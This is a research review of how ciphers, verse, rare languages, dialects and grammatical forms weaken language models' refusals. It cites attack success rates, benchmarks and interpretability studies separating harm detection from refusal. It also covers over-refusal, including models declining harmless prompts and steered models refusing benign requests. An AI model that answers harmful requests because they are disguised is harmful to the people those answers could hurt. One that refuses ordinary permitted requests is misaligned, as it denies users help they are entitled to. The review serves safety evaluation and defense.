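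McCoy and colleagues suggested that running code might remove the bias. A short program undoes a 12-place shift as reliably as a 13-place shift, whatever the message. Rare ciphers should therefore be much less of an obstacle for a model that can write and run programs than they were for GPT-4 in 2023.

### How much accuracy newer models keep

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) cites a line of work, starting with Yuan and colleagues' CipherChat in 2023, in which ciphers got requests past models' safety filters. The quality of the answers is a separate matter, and it differs sharply between older and newer models.

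In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much accuracy five Claude models lost when questions were put into jailbreaks. They used science questions with known answers and 28 known jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, or 20.4 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6, set to reason for as long as it could, lost 7.7%, or 7.1 percentage points.

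Weaker models mostly failed at decoding the ciphers. In transcripts from three of the models on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, successful decoding correlated strongly with correct answers (0.793). Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks that used no cipher reduced the stronger models' accuracy very little.

A model can decode a message correctly and still answer it badly. Across the models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of reasoning, and by 12.0% on a biology test that mostly requires recall. Zhu and colleagues suggest that handling a complicated prompt uses up capacity the model needs for reasoning, but they did not test this. With only five benchmarks, other differences between the tests could explain the pattern.

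The team tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak, so these losses are about right for a determined user but on the low side for a casual one. Losses may be larger on longer tasks. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on average.

Models still could not read some enciphered text in early 2026. In a test in *Rashid* (2026), a model had to translate enciphered text without knowing the cipher or the original language. It scored 36 on a measure of translation quality, compared with 61 for the same material without the cipher, and most of that 36 came from word meanings and examples that the testers had supplied. When the original language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French, the model consistently guessed English.

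That limit may not hold for a model with the right tools. By July 2026, Fluri and colleagues had tested five leading models on attacking real encryption schemes, giving them the source code and the ability to run programs. The models broke between 32 and 42 of the 49 schemes for which practical attacks were already known. This does not measure how well models understand enciphered requests, because analyzing a published design differs from reading a disguised message. But those schemes are far stronger than a simple letter substitution, and a model with similar tools might do much better on the *Rashid* test.

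### Understanding, refusal and correct answers

A simple formula connects the loss of accuracy with the loss of refusals. A harmful request succeeds only if the model understands it, does not refuse it and answers it correctly:

usable harmful answers = u(1 − r)q

Here u is the chance that the model understands the request, r is the chance that it refuses a request it has understood, and q is the chance that an answer is right. The table shows three invented cases.

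| Request | u | r | q | Understood and answered, u(1 − r) | Usable, u(1 − r)q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prose | 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Verse | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Hard cipher | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.064 |

Verse is the most dangerous of the three, although the model refuses the cipher least often. Going from prose to verse makes the model ten times as likely to answer a request it understands (0.5, up from 0.05), while uq, the chance of both understanding and being right, drops by only a fifth. Going from verse to the cipher makes the model only 1.6 times as likely to answer a request it understands, and uq falls to a ninth.

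The risk peaks at moderate unfamiliarity. Once a model has stopped refusing most requests in a strange style, making the style stranger can reduce refusals only a little further, but it makes the requests much harder for the model to understand. There is no such peak if refusals decline no faster than understanding as the style gets stranger. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gave fewer unsafe answers to verse than to prose in the poetry study.

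A more capable model moves the peak toward stranger styles. Suppose a new model reads the hard cipher 90% of the time and answers correctly 80% of the time, but its safety training has not changed, so r is still 0.2. The cipher's score rises from 0.064 to 0.576. If the new model also understands all verse and answers it as well as prose, the score for verse rises only to 0.45, and the cipher becomes the more dangerous of the two. To bring the cipher's score back down to 0.064, the model would have to refuse about 91% of the enciphered requests it understands, up from 20%. This arithmetic supports Wei and colleagues' argument that safety training has to keep pace with ability.

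OffTopicEval allows a rough check because Lei and colleagues measured refusals as well as accuracy. They set up assistants for particular jobs, such as banking, and told them to decline questions on other subjects. They then asked exam questions in plain form and in versions that looked relevant to the job. The last column of the table shows the share of questions each model did not refuse multiplied by its accuracy, as a proxy for uq.

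| Model | Accuracy, plain → reworded | Refusals of off-topic questions | Estimated correct off-topic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.5% → 71.3% | 69.7% → 4.2% | 25% → 68% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.4% → 67.4% | 94.2% → 18.2% | 5% → 55% |
| Mistral 24B | 80.8% → 68.2% | 99.9% → 76.4% | under 1% → 16% |
| Phi-4 15B | 81.8% → 68.8% | 83.7% → 27.8% | 13% → 50% |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.3% → 70.9% | 81.9% → 24.0% | 15% → 54% |

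Refusals fell further than accuracy in all five models. The drop in accuracy was far too small to offset this, so each model would have given many more correct answers to questions it should have declined.

The estimates are crude because the refusal rates are averages over 21 assistants, while the accuracy figures come from the banking version alone. Multiplying the two also assumes that models refuse easy and hard questions equally often. In addition, the questions were harmless, and safety training may make models refuse dangerous requests more reliably than a developer's instructions make a bank assistant refuse questions about astronomy.

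### What a failed refusal yields

Measuring q for dangerous requests is difficult, because few people can tell whether a weapon design would work and nobody should test it. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by making models refuse harmless questions that have known answers. They trained or instructed Llama 3.1 models to decline questions in mathematics or biology, used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers anyway, and marked the answers. They defined the "jailbreak tax" as the share of accuracy lost:

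tax = (A₀ − A₁) ÷ A₀

A₀ is the accuracy of the original model, before the researchers trained it to refuse. A₁ is the accuracy of the trained model on the questions it answered after a jailbreak.

Jailbreaks that got past refusals about equally often differed greatly in how much they reduced the models' accuracy. Some left it almost unchanged, while others, especially those that substantially rewrote the question, cut it by up to 92% on mathematics. With the least damaging jailbreaks, the models recovered nearly all of the ability they had before they were taught to refuse, so the losses came from the jailbreaks rather than the refusal training.

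One of their experiments controlled for strange wording. To trigger Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing refusals, they rewrote school mathematics problems with alarming words such as "bomb". Odd vocabulary might itself cause mistakes, so they also wrote matching harmless versions about things like unicorns and magic potions. They kept a problem only if the model could solve its harmless version. This applies the idea behind benign twins to accuracy instead of refusals.

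The tax counts misreading and poor answering together. If a model answered every request and was wrong whenever it had misread one, A₁ would equal uq. With the invented numbers above, the tax would then be 20% for verse and 91% for the hard cipher. Misreading would contribute more to the cipher's tax than poor answering would. The transcripts that Zhu and colleagues examined are valuable because they show the reading step on its own.

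Nikolić and colleagues report that an earlier benchmark had similar results. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that applying jailbreak techniques to MMLU questions lowered accuracy. Its scoring system gives refusals a zero and counts a reply with no relevant content as a refusal. It therefore scores many misreadings as refusals, as a judge with only two labels does.

That difference matters when a developer releases a better model. Refusals can still provide protection if the new model has similar safety training, but any protection that came from misreading disappears once the model can read the request. The average loss fell from 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% for Opus 4.6, which suggests that this is already happening. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on degraded answers when arguing that a model is safe to release.

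### Do smaller models resist verse better?

If misreading protects weak models, small models should give fewer unsafe answers to harmful verse. In their poetry study, Bisconti and colleagues say they found this "scale paradox", in which smaller models "consistently refuse more often" than larger ones from the same provider, citing the GPT-5, Claude and Grok families. Those examples rest largely on the study's 20 handwritten poems, but its 1,200 machine-written poems are a much better test.

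| Family | ASR on machine-written verse, from smaller to larger model | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | nano 1.47%, mini 3.73%, GPT-5 6.14% | Rises |
| Claude | Haiku 4.5 0.60%, Sonnet 4.5 9.69%, Opus 4.1 5.45% | Rises, then falls |
| Gemini 2.5 | Flash-Lite 64.77%, Flash 65.79%, Pro 66.73% | Flat |
| Grok 4 | Fast 35.58%, Grok 4 34.40% | Flat |
| Llama 4 | Scout 49.61%, Maverick 43.44% | Falls |
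| Qwen3 | 32B 69.05%, Max 55.44% | Falls |
| gpt-oss | 20b 23.26%, 120b 8.94% | Falls |

Only the GPT-5 family clearly fits the claim across all its model sizes. In the Llama 4, Qwen3 and gpt-oss families, the larger model gave fewer unsafe answers, by more than 14 points for gpt-oss. The two-point spread among the Gemini models could be due to chance. Grok does not fit even on the handwritten poems, where Grok 4 gave unsafe answers to 35% and Grok 4 Fast to 45%. The table's order for GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok is guessed from the product names because their developers do not publish the models' sizes.

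The plain-prose results help explain why the families differ. Within the GPT-5 family, the prose rates were 0.82% for nano, 2.16% for mini and 1.10% for the full model, so the rate rose steadily with size only in verse, as one would expect if nano had trouble with the poems. For gpt-oss, the smaller model was already weaker in prose, at 3.88% compared with 0.82% for the larger one. Its refusals seem to have been less reliable in general, and verse widened the gap.

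Bisconti and colleagues suggest two reasons for low rates in small models, and say both need checking. A small model may fail to work out what a metaphor refers to (a low u), or it may refuse anything odd by default (a high r). Asking the model to explain harmless poems of similar difficulty would test the first explanation, and giving it benign twins in verse would test the second. A developer would want to know which is true of GPT-5 nano, because a high r caused by suspicion of poetry would annoy ordinary users, while a low u would not protect a more capable successor.

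Ability has a clearer effect with ciphers. Wei and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both found that stronger models could read ciphers that weaker ones could not. Most verse is far easier to read than a cipher, so many of the models in the poetry study probably understood most of the poems. If so, size would matter less and the quality of each developer's safety training would matter more. Consistent with this, the table shows that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the smallest of its family, gave unsafe answers to verse more than ten times as often as the full GPT-5.

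## Rare languages and dialects

Translation tests the effect of wording more cleanly than verse does. A good translation changes every word of a request without adding a task or disguising anything, so if refusals fall, mismatched generalization is the natural explanation. The amount of available training text also varies enormously between languages. English makes up about 42.6% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, while Swahili, which has more than 100 million speakers, makes up about 0.01%.

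### From GPT-4 to sixty languages

Early results suggested that the rarer the language, the weaker a model's refusals. In October 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach got past GPT-4's refusals by translating harmful English requests into low-resource languages, meaning those with little training text. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, put the success rate at nearly 80%. Deng and colleagues studied ten languages the same month and, according to *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), also found harmful answers more likely in low-resource languages.

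Newer models do not follow that rule consistently. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (October 2026), researchers at ETH Zurich tested eight open models on 200 requests from the HarmBench benchmark in 60 languages, including the original English, and on 500 requests from a second collection, WildGuard, in 44 languages. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for the original English requests and the average for the translated ones.

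| Model | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, translated | WildGuard, English | WildGuard, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 2.8% | 10.7% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 3.2% | 14.2% |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 4.3% | 10.5% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
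| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Olmo 3.1 fits the old rule, since it refused or safely handled every HarmBench request in English but failed on about one in seven after translation. Llama 3.3 showed the opposite pattern, with a lower rate of unsafe answers in other languages than in English. It gave 26 unsafe answers out of 200 in English (13.0%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 18%), so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Qwen3.5 stayed under 1% throughout. Gemma 4 did slightly better after translation on one set of requests and worse on the other.

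All eight models were given the same requests in the same languages. Llama gave fewer unsafe answers in other languages than in English, and Qwen's rate stayed near zero, so switching from English is not enough on its own to weaken a model's safety. The differences between models must come largely from how developers built and trained them.

These averages combine widely used languages with rare ones, so they can't rule out an effect of rarity. The translated versions also varied in phrasing and harmful terms, so part of each change may come from rewording rather than translation.

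*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) gives separate averages for high-resource and low-resource languages. All seven open models in its comparison had a higher attack success rate in the low-resource group. For Llama 3.1 8B the rate rose from 2.02% to 18.49%, but for the most resistant model it rose only from 0.81% to 1.16%. The weakest model gave unsafe answers to 26.02% of requests in high-resource languages, more than Llama 3.1 8B did in low-resource ones. A given model is therefore often less safe in a rarer language, but a language's rarity is a poor guide to the risk unless the model is also known.

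Government institutes found similarly uneven results with two older models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, January 2026) reports tests in ten languages by bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. People judged whether each answer was safe and relevant. On average, 85.1% of answers passed for one model and 73.7% for the other, and every language came within roughly 10 to 15% of English.

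English usually scored best, except on privacy, where it scored about 8% below the top-scoring language for one model and 14% below for the other. Annotators noticed that some English answers warned about privacy and then explained how to find the information anyway. Most of the results come from a single run, so small differences between languages are unreliable.

In Cantonese, the models gave unacceptable answers about as often as in English, but often to different requests. A developer who fixed only the English failures would miss many of the Cantonese ones.

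### Local requests narrow the gap

Translated benchmarks refer to the same people, institutions and crimes as the English originals. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, June 2026) compared three sets of harmful requests in English and seven African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili, Yoruba and Xhosa. The first set contained direct translations of 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public English benchmark. The second contained the same requests adapted to African settings. For the third, people in Nigeria wrote 343 new requests, which translators then adapted for each language.

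The table gives the ASR in English and the average across the seven African languages for six of the models.

| Model | Direct translations: English → African | Adapted requests: English → African | New local requests: English → African |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.0% → 32.1% | 17.0% → 37.7% | 22.7% → 29.7% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.0% → 19.3% | 12.0% → 20.3% | 22.2% → 19.8% |
| GPT-4o | 3.0% → 15.0% | 23.0% → 28.1% | 23.6% → 26.0% |
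| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0% → 18.3% | 21.0% → 22.6% | 23.3% → 21.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0% → 4.4% | 11.0% → 7.9% | 19.8% → 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.0% → 2.9% | 7.0% → 11.4% | 9.3% → 12.7% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave almost no unsafe answers to machine-written verse, but it gave unsafe answers to 58 of the 100 directly translated requests in Yoruba, compared with 2 in English.

Akinode and colleagues conclude that translated benchmarks understate the danger, because local requests drew more unsafe answers. The English results complicate that conclusion. With local requests, DeepSeek 3.2's rate of unsafe answers rose from zero to 22.2% in English, but its average across African languages hardly changed. For every model in the table except GPT-5.2, the African languages' disadvantage relative to English shrank or disappeared with local requests.

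Developers may have trained their models on English requests much like those in JailbreakBench, which would make English look unusually safe on that benchmark and less so on unfamiliar subjects. But the local requests may also have been less plainly harmful or harder to refuse. The team removed new requests that GPT-5.2 refused too easily, which makes that set harder than the translated one, particularly for GPT-5.2.

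When the ETH Zurich researchers added local references while keeping more of the request fixed, the attack success rate usually fell (in five of seven models on HarmBench). When they changed only the references, local and generic ones led to unsafe answers about equally often, but the two versions overlapped on fewer than half of the behaviors that drew unsafe answers. Local details seem to change which requests get past a model more than how many do.

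### When an incoherent answer counts as safe

As with misread ciphers, a judge with only two labels normally counts an irrelevant or meaningless reply as safe. In *AFRIGUARD*, a study of ten African languages, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (October 2026) call this "incidental non-assistance", meaning that the model fails to help because it handles the language poorly, not because it detected the danger. They warn that measuring refusals without checking the quality of the language can overstate safety.

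Human labels from TukaBench show how large the error can be. Three native speakers of each language labeled answers from GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Grok 3, Grok 4 and DeepSeek 3.2 to the same 50 harmful requests.

| Language | Refused | Unsafe | Off-target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 61.6% | 29.2% | 9.2% |
| Hausa | 42.8% | 47.6% | 9.6% |
| Chichewa | 36.4% | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Yoruba | 26.8% | 34.4% | 38.8% |
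| Igbo | 26.8% | 22.0% | 51.2% |
| Amharic | 15.2% | 21.6% | 63.2% |

Amharic has the lowest ASR in the table, but this apparent safety comes mostly from the models' failure to understand the requests (a low u in the earlier formula). The models refused only 15.2% of the Amharic requests, and nearly two thirds of their answers were off-target. Swahili has a higher ASR but four times as many refusals.

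Amharic has more training text than several of the other languages, so rarity is not the whole explanation. Akinode and colleagues suspect that its Ge'ez script also contributes. Tokenizers, the programs that divide text into pieces for a model, split Ge'ez script into many more pieces than the Latin alphabet, which may make it harder for the model to follow.

The same pattern holds across 16 models tested in English and six African languages. Refusals fell from about 78% in English to 63% in the African languages, but unsafe answers rose only from about 16% to 17%, because nearly all the lost refusals became off-target answers. The clearest case is GPT-3.5, the oldest model, which refused 56.3% of requests in English and 17.8% in the African languages. Its attack success rate still fell slightly, from 39.9% to 38.1%, so a judge that could only label answers safe or unsafe would have rated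 it safer in the African languages.

The ETH Zurich ASR also counts only unsafe compliance, so some of Llama 3.3's improvement after translation may come from misunderstanding rather than better refusal. Qwen3.5's low rates are easier to trust, since in TukaBench it refused 77.3% of harmful requests in African languages and gave off-target answers to 14.8%.

Mixing languages is one way to check this reasoning. When Akinode and colleagues put English words into the locally written requests, the models gave fewer off-target answers, as one would expect if the English helped them understand. But instead of rising, unsafe answers fell slightly on average for all six models in the comparison, so the English seems to have also helped the models recognize requests they should refuse.

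AfriGuard scores each answer separately for safety and for language quality, so that models don't get credit for nonsense. Llama 3.1 8B's safety score fell from 76.0 out of 100 in English to 32.2 in the African languages, and its language score fell from 74.1 to 8.4. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, kept almost all of its safety score (98.8 in English, 96.7 in the African languages). Its language score fell more, from 99.0 to 86.2, but was still high enough to show that its safety in these languages doesn't depend on an inability to use them.

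Model judges are also less reliable in some languages. In TukaBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with the human majority on 80% of Swahili answers but only 57% of Amharic ones. Newer judges from Google and Anthropic did only a few points better overall. The problem extends beyond low-resource languages. In the government exercise, the model judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones. The judge's most common error was accepting an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content, which makes models look safer than they are.

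### What the dialect study compared

Dialect changes wording less than translation does, and a dialect's speakers often live in the same country and use the same chatbot as speakers of the standard form. In April 2026, Haq and Saldías reported in *Dialect vs Demographics* that using a dialect cut the odds of refusal by 99.88%. They called this a "dialect jailbreak", but the study's design does not support that name.

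In one study, researchers asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B to complete fragments of Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. The fragments were harmless and in standard English, and only the instruction before each one changed. In three versions, the user wrote in standard English and stated a job and an identity, such as "Black" or "White". In the other three, the user stated no identity and wrote the instruction in African American English, Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) or standard English. Qwen never refused, so the refusal results come from Gemma alone.

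| Instruction | Refusals out of 2,201 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English, says he is Black | 637 | 28.9% |
| Standard English, says he is White | 455 | 20.7% |
| Standard English, says he is Singaporean | 414 | 18.8% |
| African American English, no stated identity | 119 | 5.4% |
| Standard English, no stated identity | 100 | 4.5% |
| Singlish, no stated identity | 18 | 0.8% |

The 99.88% figure comes from comparing the bottom three rows with the top three, so a third of the "dialect" group is standard English. The main difference between the two groups is whether the user introduced himself.

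The statistical method also produces a larger fall than the raw counts do. The odds of refusal, meaning refusals divided by non-refusals, are 1,506 ÷ 5,097 for the top three rows and 237 ÷ 6,366 for the bottom three, a fall of 87%. Haq and Saldías got 99.88% from a model that estimates a separate baseline for each fragment. Because some fragments drew refusals far more readily than others, the change in odds for a single fragment is much larger than the change in the overall odds.

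The rows without a stated identity isolate the effect of dialect. In those rows, Gemma refused slightly more often in African American English than in standard English, though the difference could be chance, and much less often in Singlish. But almost 98% of the "refusals" in the study were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt. There were five explicit refusals in standard English, three in African American English and two in Singlish. The study also used only one wording per dialect, so the Singlish instruction may simply have made the task clearer.

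The study does give good evidence of a different problem, unequal service on harmless tasks. The instructions from the "Black" and "White" users differed by one word, yet Gemma failed to complete 28.9% of the fragments for one and 20.7% for the other. This result is not evidence about whether dialect helps a harmful request succeed, a question Haq and Saldías leave to future work.

In May 2026, a small test in *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?* (Xu, 2026) used plain translations of 50 harmful requests into Shanghainese and Cantonese. Neither GPT-4o nor DeepSeek-Reasoner gave more than two unsafe answers in either dialect, or more than one in English.

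There is more reason to expect dialect to reduce accuracy. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which AI systems did worse on language-understanding tasks when prompts were in African American English. Haq and Saldías point to possible causes at several stages of training. Developers' filters for pretraining text remove much of this dialect, which makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major collections. Models that score answers during reinforcement learning were also about 4% less accurate, on average, on text in the dialect, and often gave the standard version a higher score.

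In their own experiment, Haq and Saldías report slightly better answers for users who wrote in dialect than for users who stated an identity. The gain was about 0.015 on a scale that runs to 1, and they scored each completion by how closely it matched the original Wikipedia sentence. The gain is too small, and the score too indirect a measure of correctness, to outweigh the other evidence.

### English refusals that were mistakes

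A higher refusal rate in English does not always mean better protection. In a study reported in August 2026, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete 4,900 neutral sentences in English and the same sentences in Swahili. The sentences named groups by race, religion, age and other traits, in forms such as "A … is known for". GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English sentences and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini refused none in either language.

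GPT-5.2 had little reason to refuse neutral sentences, so its refusals in English were errors. Of the 169 refusals, 104 concerned race or ethnicity, and the model refused 17.8% of the sentences about a "Black person". Zhang and colleagues infer that particular English words trigger refusals, whatever the sentence means.

That may be true of these mistaken refusals, but it cannot be true of all refusals by GPT-5.2. In TukaBench, the model refused all 100 harmful requests that were directly translated into Swahili. It can therefore refuse dangerous requests in Swahili but, unlike in English, it does not seem to react to the mere mention of certain groups.

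A model judge found stereotypes in 43.4% of GPT-5.2's English completions and 44.8% of its Swahili ones. For race and ethnicity, the rate rose from 39.2% in English to 51.2% in Swahili. The refusals missing in Swahili may account for some of that rise, if the judge counted each English refusal as free of stereotypes. The Swahili sentences were also machine-translated, and native speakers found recurring errors in them.

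### Two harms to speakers

A model may more readily write scams, threats or election disinformation in a poorly covered language, and speakers of that language are the people most likely to receive them. The model may also respond to these speakers' own harmless requests with refusals, wrong answers or nonsense.

Some models are both less safe and less useful in African languages than in English. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave far more unsafe answers in the African languages. When Akinode and colleagues gave it harmless versions of the JailbreakBench requests, 12% of its English answers were off-target, compared with an average of 39% in six African languages. Claude Opus 4.8 answered harmful requests unsafely slightly less often in the African languages overall than in English, but its off-target answers to harmless requests rose from 16% in English to 28%.

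Over-refusal can be severe for some combinations of model and language. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports that a version of Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. Among the eight models in the ETH Zurich tests, gpt-oss-20b was one of the hardest to misuse in translation, but it refused 31.8% of the benign twins for HarmBench and 45.1% of those for WildGuard. The true over-refusal rates are probably lower, because human reviewers agreed that only 65% of the supposedly harmless requests they checked were harmless. Models seem to refuse harmless medical questions less often. In *HealMed* (2026), GPT-4o had the highest refusal rate of four models, but it refused only 1.5% of questions in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu.

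Lower accuracy is a more widespread problem than refusal. In the comparison of high-resource and low-resource languages, the average correctness of a Llama 8B model's answers fell from 3.93 to 2.67 on a five-point scale, while a 70B version's fell only from 4.60 to 4.01. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify social media posts that described a source of stress. Its accuracy was 90.3% on the English posts and 82.3% on Swahili translations, although poor translations may explain part of the drop.

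Better ability in a language makes a model more useful, but it can also lead to more unsafe answers if safety training does not keep up. Grok 3 gave off-target answers to about 50% of harmful requests written locally in Amharic, compared with about 27% for its successor, Grok 4.3. Unsafe answers rose from 13.1% to 18.4%. Grok 4.3 also refused more requests, but this increase was smaller than the drop in off-target answers.

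## What happens inside the model when style changes

When a model answers a harmful request in an unusual style, it may have missed the harm, or it may have recognized the harm and answered anyway. The earlier formula for usable harmful answers hides this difference inside r, the chance that a model refuses a request it has understood. If we ignore refusals for other reasons, r is a product of two chances:

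r = h × s

Suppose a model refuses every harmful request written in ordinary prose but only half of those written in verse. It may be recognizing only half of the verse requests as harmful and refusing all of those, or recognizing all of them and refusing only half. The answers would look the same in both cases. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) makes the general point that output alone cannot separate the two failures.

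According to *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, a model that has lost the internal signal of harm needs more or better safety data, but if the signal is still there, developers need to fix how the model uses it. Researchers have to examine the model's internal activity to tell which is the case, and outsiders can do that only when a developer has published the model itself.

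### Probes, features and directions

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its state, and updates that state layer by layer. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens. A small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token's state separately and adds its own result:

new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

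A state is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to directions in this space, so that a state further along a direction expresses its concept more strongly.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these states. They might record a model's states for some harmful and harmless requests, train the probe to tell the two groups apart, and test it on new requests. High accuracy shows that the states contain information that separates the groups, but not that the model uses this information or even that the information concerns harm. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious requests scored above 98% on data like their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on data from other sources. The study attributes this drop to the probes having learned superficial patterns.

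A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each state from only a few of them. Since each feature is active on few inputs, people can often guess its meaning from the texts that activate it most. A language model usually writes the labels for the features, so they are only rough descriptions.

Steering tests whether a direction affects behavior. Researchers push the model's states along the direction while it works and see how its answers change.

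Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used steering to study refusals in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and subtracted one average state from the other:

refusal direction = average state for harmful instructions − average state for harmless instructions

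They calculated this difference at every layer for each formatting token between the user's message and the answer. They then kept the version that controlled refusals best while changing little else.

Removing this direction from the models' states largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". Refusal in these models therefore depended heavily on one signal. But the models had refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so the subtraction could not show whether the direction represented harm or the decision to refuse.

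### Harm and refusal as separate signals

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones it had refused. They compared the model's states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the chat format's markers.

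When the model answered a harmful request, its internal states at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but by the end of the prompt they resembled those for harmless requests that it answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. So the model seemed to detect harm by the end of the request and to settle on refusing or answering a few tokens later.

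Zhao and colleagues then calculated a harmfulness direction from the states at the end of the request. To check that it represented harm, they added a question to harmless requests, asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the model along the harmfulness direction changed its reply from "No" to "Certainly", while it generally kept saying "No" when pushed along the refusal direction. They concluded that the refusal direction produces refusals without changing the model's judgment of harm.

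That conclusion is only partly secure. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* pointed out that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The team replied that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by making the model produce words typical of refusals. If "No" is one of those words, steering the model along that direction could hide a change in its judgment. The result for the harmfulness direction does not have this problem, because "Certainly" is the opposite of a refusal.

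Some of the jailbreaks that Zhao and colleagues tested weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong. Other researchers have since found similar separations. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions diverge in certain layers, most of all in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and that the same structure appears in five model families. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a study of models that can skip layers to save computation, 62 of 200 harmful prompts produced a readable danger signal at layer 20 but still led to a harmful answer. In some cases, running or skipping a single later layer reversed the outcome.

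The refusal signal also seems to appear later in training than the knowledge it should draw on. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tracked both through the published training stages of OLMo 3 7B. The paper compares directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. After 1,000 steps, the directions that represent moral content were already close to their final pretraining form, with a similarity of 0.869, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) only rotated them, by about 40 degrees. The finished model's refusal direction had a similarity of 0.155 to its nearest counterpart in the pretrained model, so safety training must have built most of it.

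Reblitz-Richardson then swapped parts of the moral information between 42 matched pairs of requests. The more he swapped, the more the model's moral judgments changed, but the effect on refusal stopped growing once he had swapped a single harm signal. Refusal in OLMo 3 therefore seems to use little of the model's moral information. This would explain how a change of style could weaken refusals and leave that information intact. The result may not apply to other models, because a similar but less thorough test suggested that Llama 3.1 8B uses broader moral information when it refuses.

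A single refusal direction is also a simplification. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing to help with a crime, answer an unclear question or attempt a task the model cannot do. In Gemma 2 9B, the similarity between two of these directions ranged from 0.92, for hate speech and crime, to about zero, for incomplete requests and mistaken refusals of harmless requests. Yet pushing three models strongly along almost any of these directions made them refuse both harmful and harmless requests. The main difference was the reason the models gave. The refusal direction is still a useful measure of how close a model is to refusing, but it is little help in identifying the reason.

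### What a change of grammar does

In Mood Matters (August 2026), Klerings and colleagues applied all these tools to restyled requests. They tested eight grammatical forms: commands, statements, conditionals, noun phrases, and questions in the present, past, future and passive. For each of the 16 models, they compared commands with the form that most often drew an unsafe answer in ten tries.

The attack success rate (ASR) rose for every model, from 15 percentage points for Tulu 3 70B to 71 points for Apertus 8B. Picking the worst form after seeing the results probably exaggerated the effect very little, because conditionals were the worst form for every model. Larger models were not reliably better, and in the Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek families, their ASR rose more than that of smaller models.

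To find out whether the models still represented the harm, Klerings and colleagues trained probes to separate harmful commands from harmless ones on similar subjects. When tested on other requests, the probes were around 70% accurate in all eight forms, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers concluded that the models represent harm about equally well whatever the grammar, and that refusals fail at a later step.

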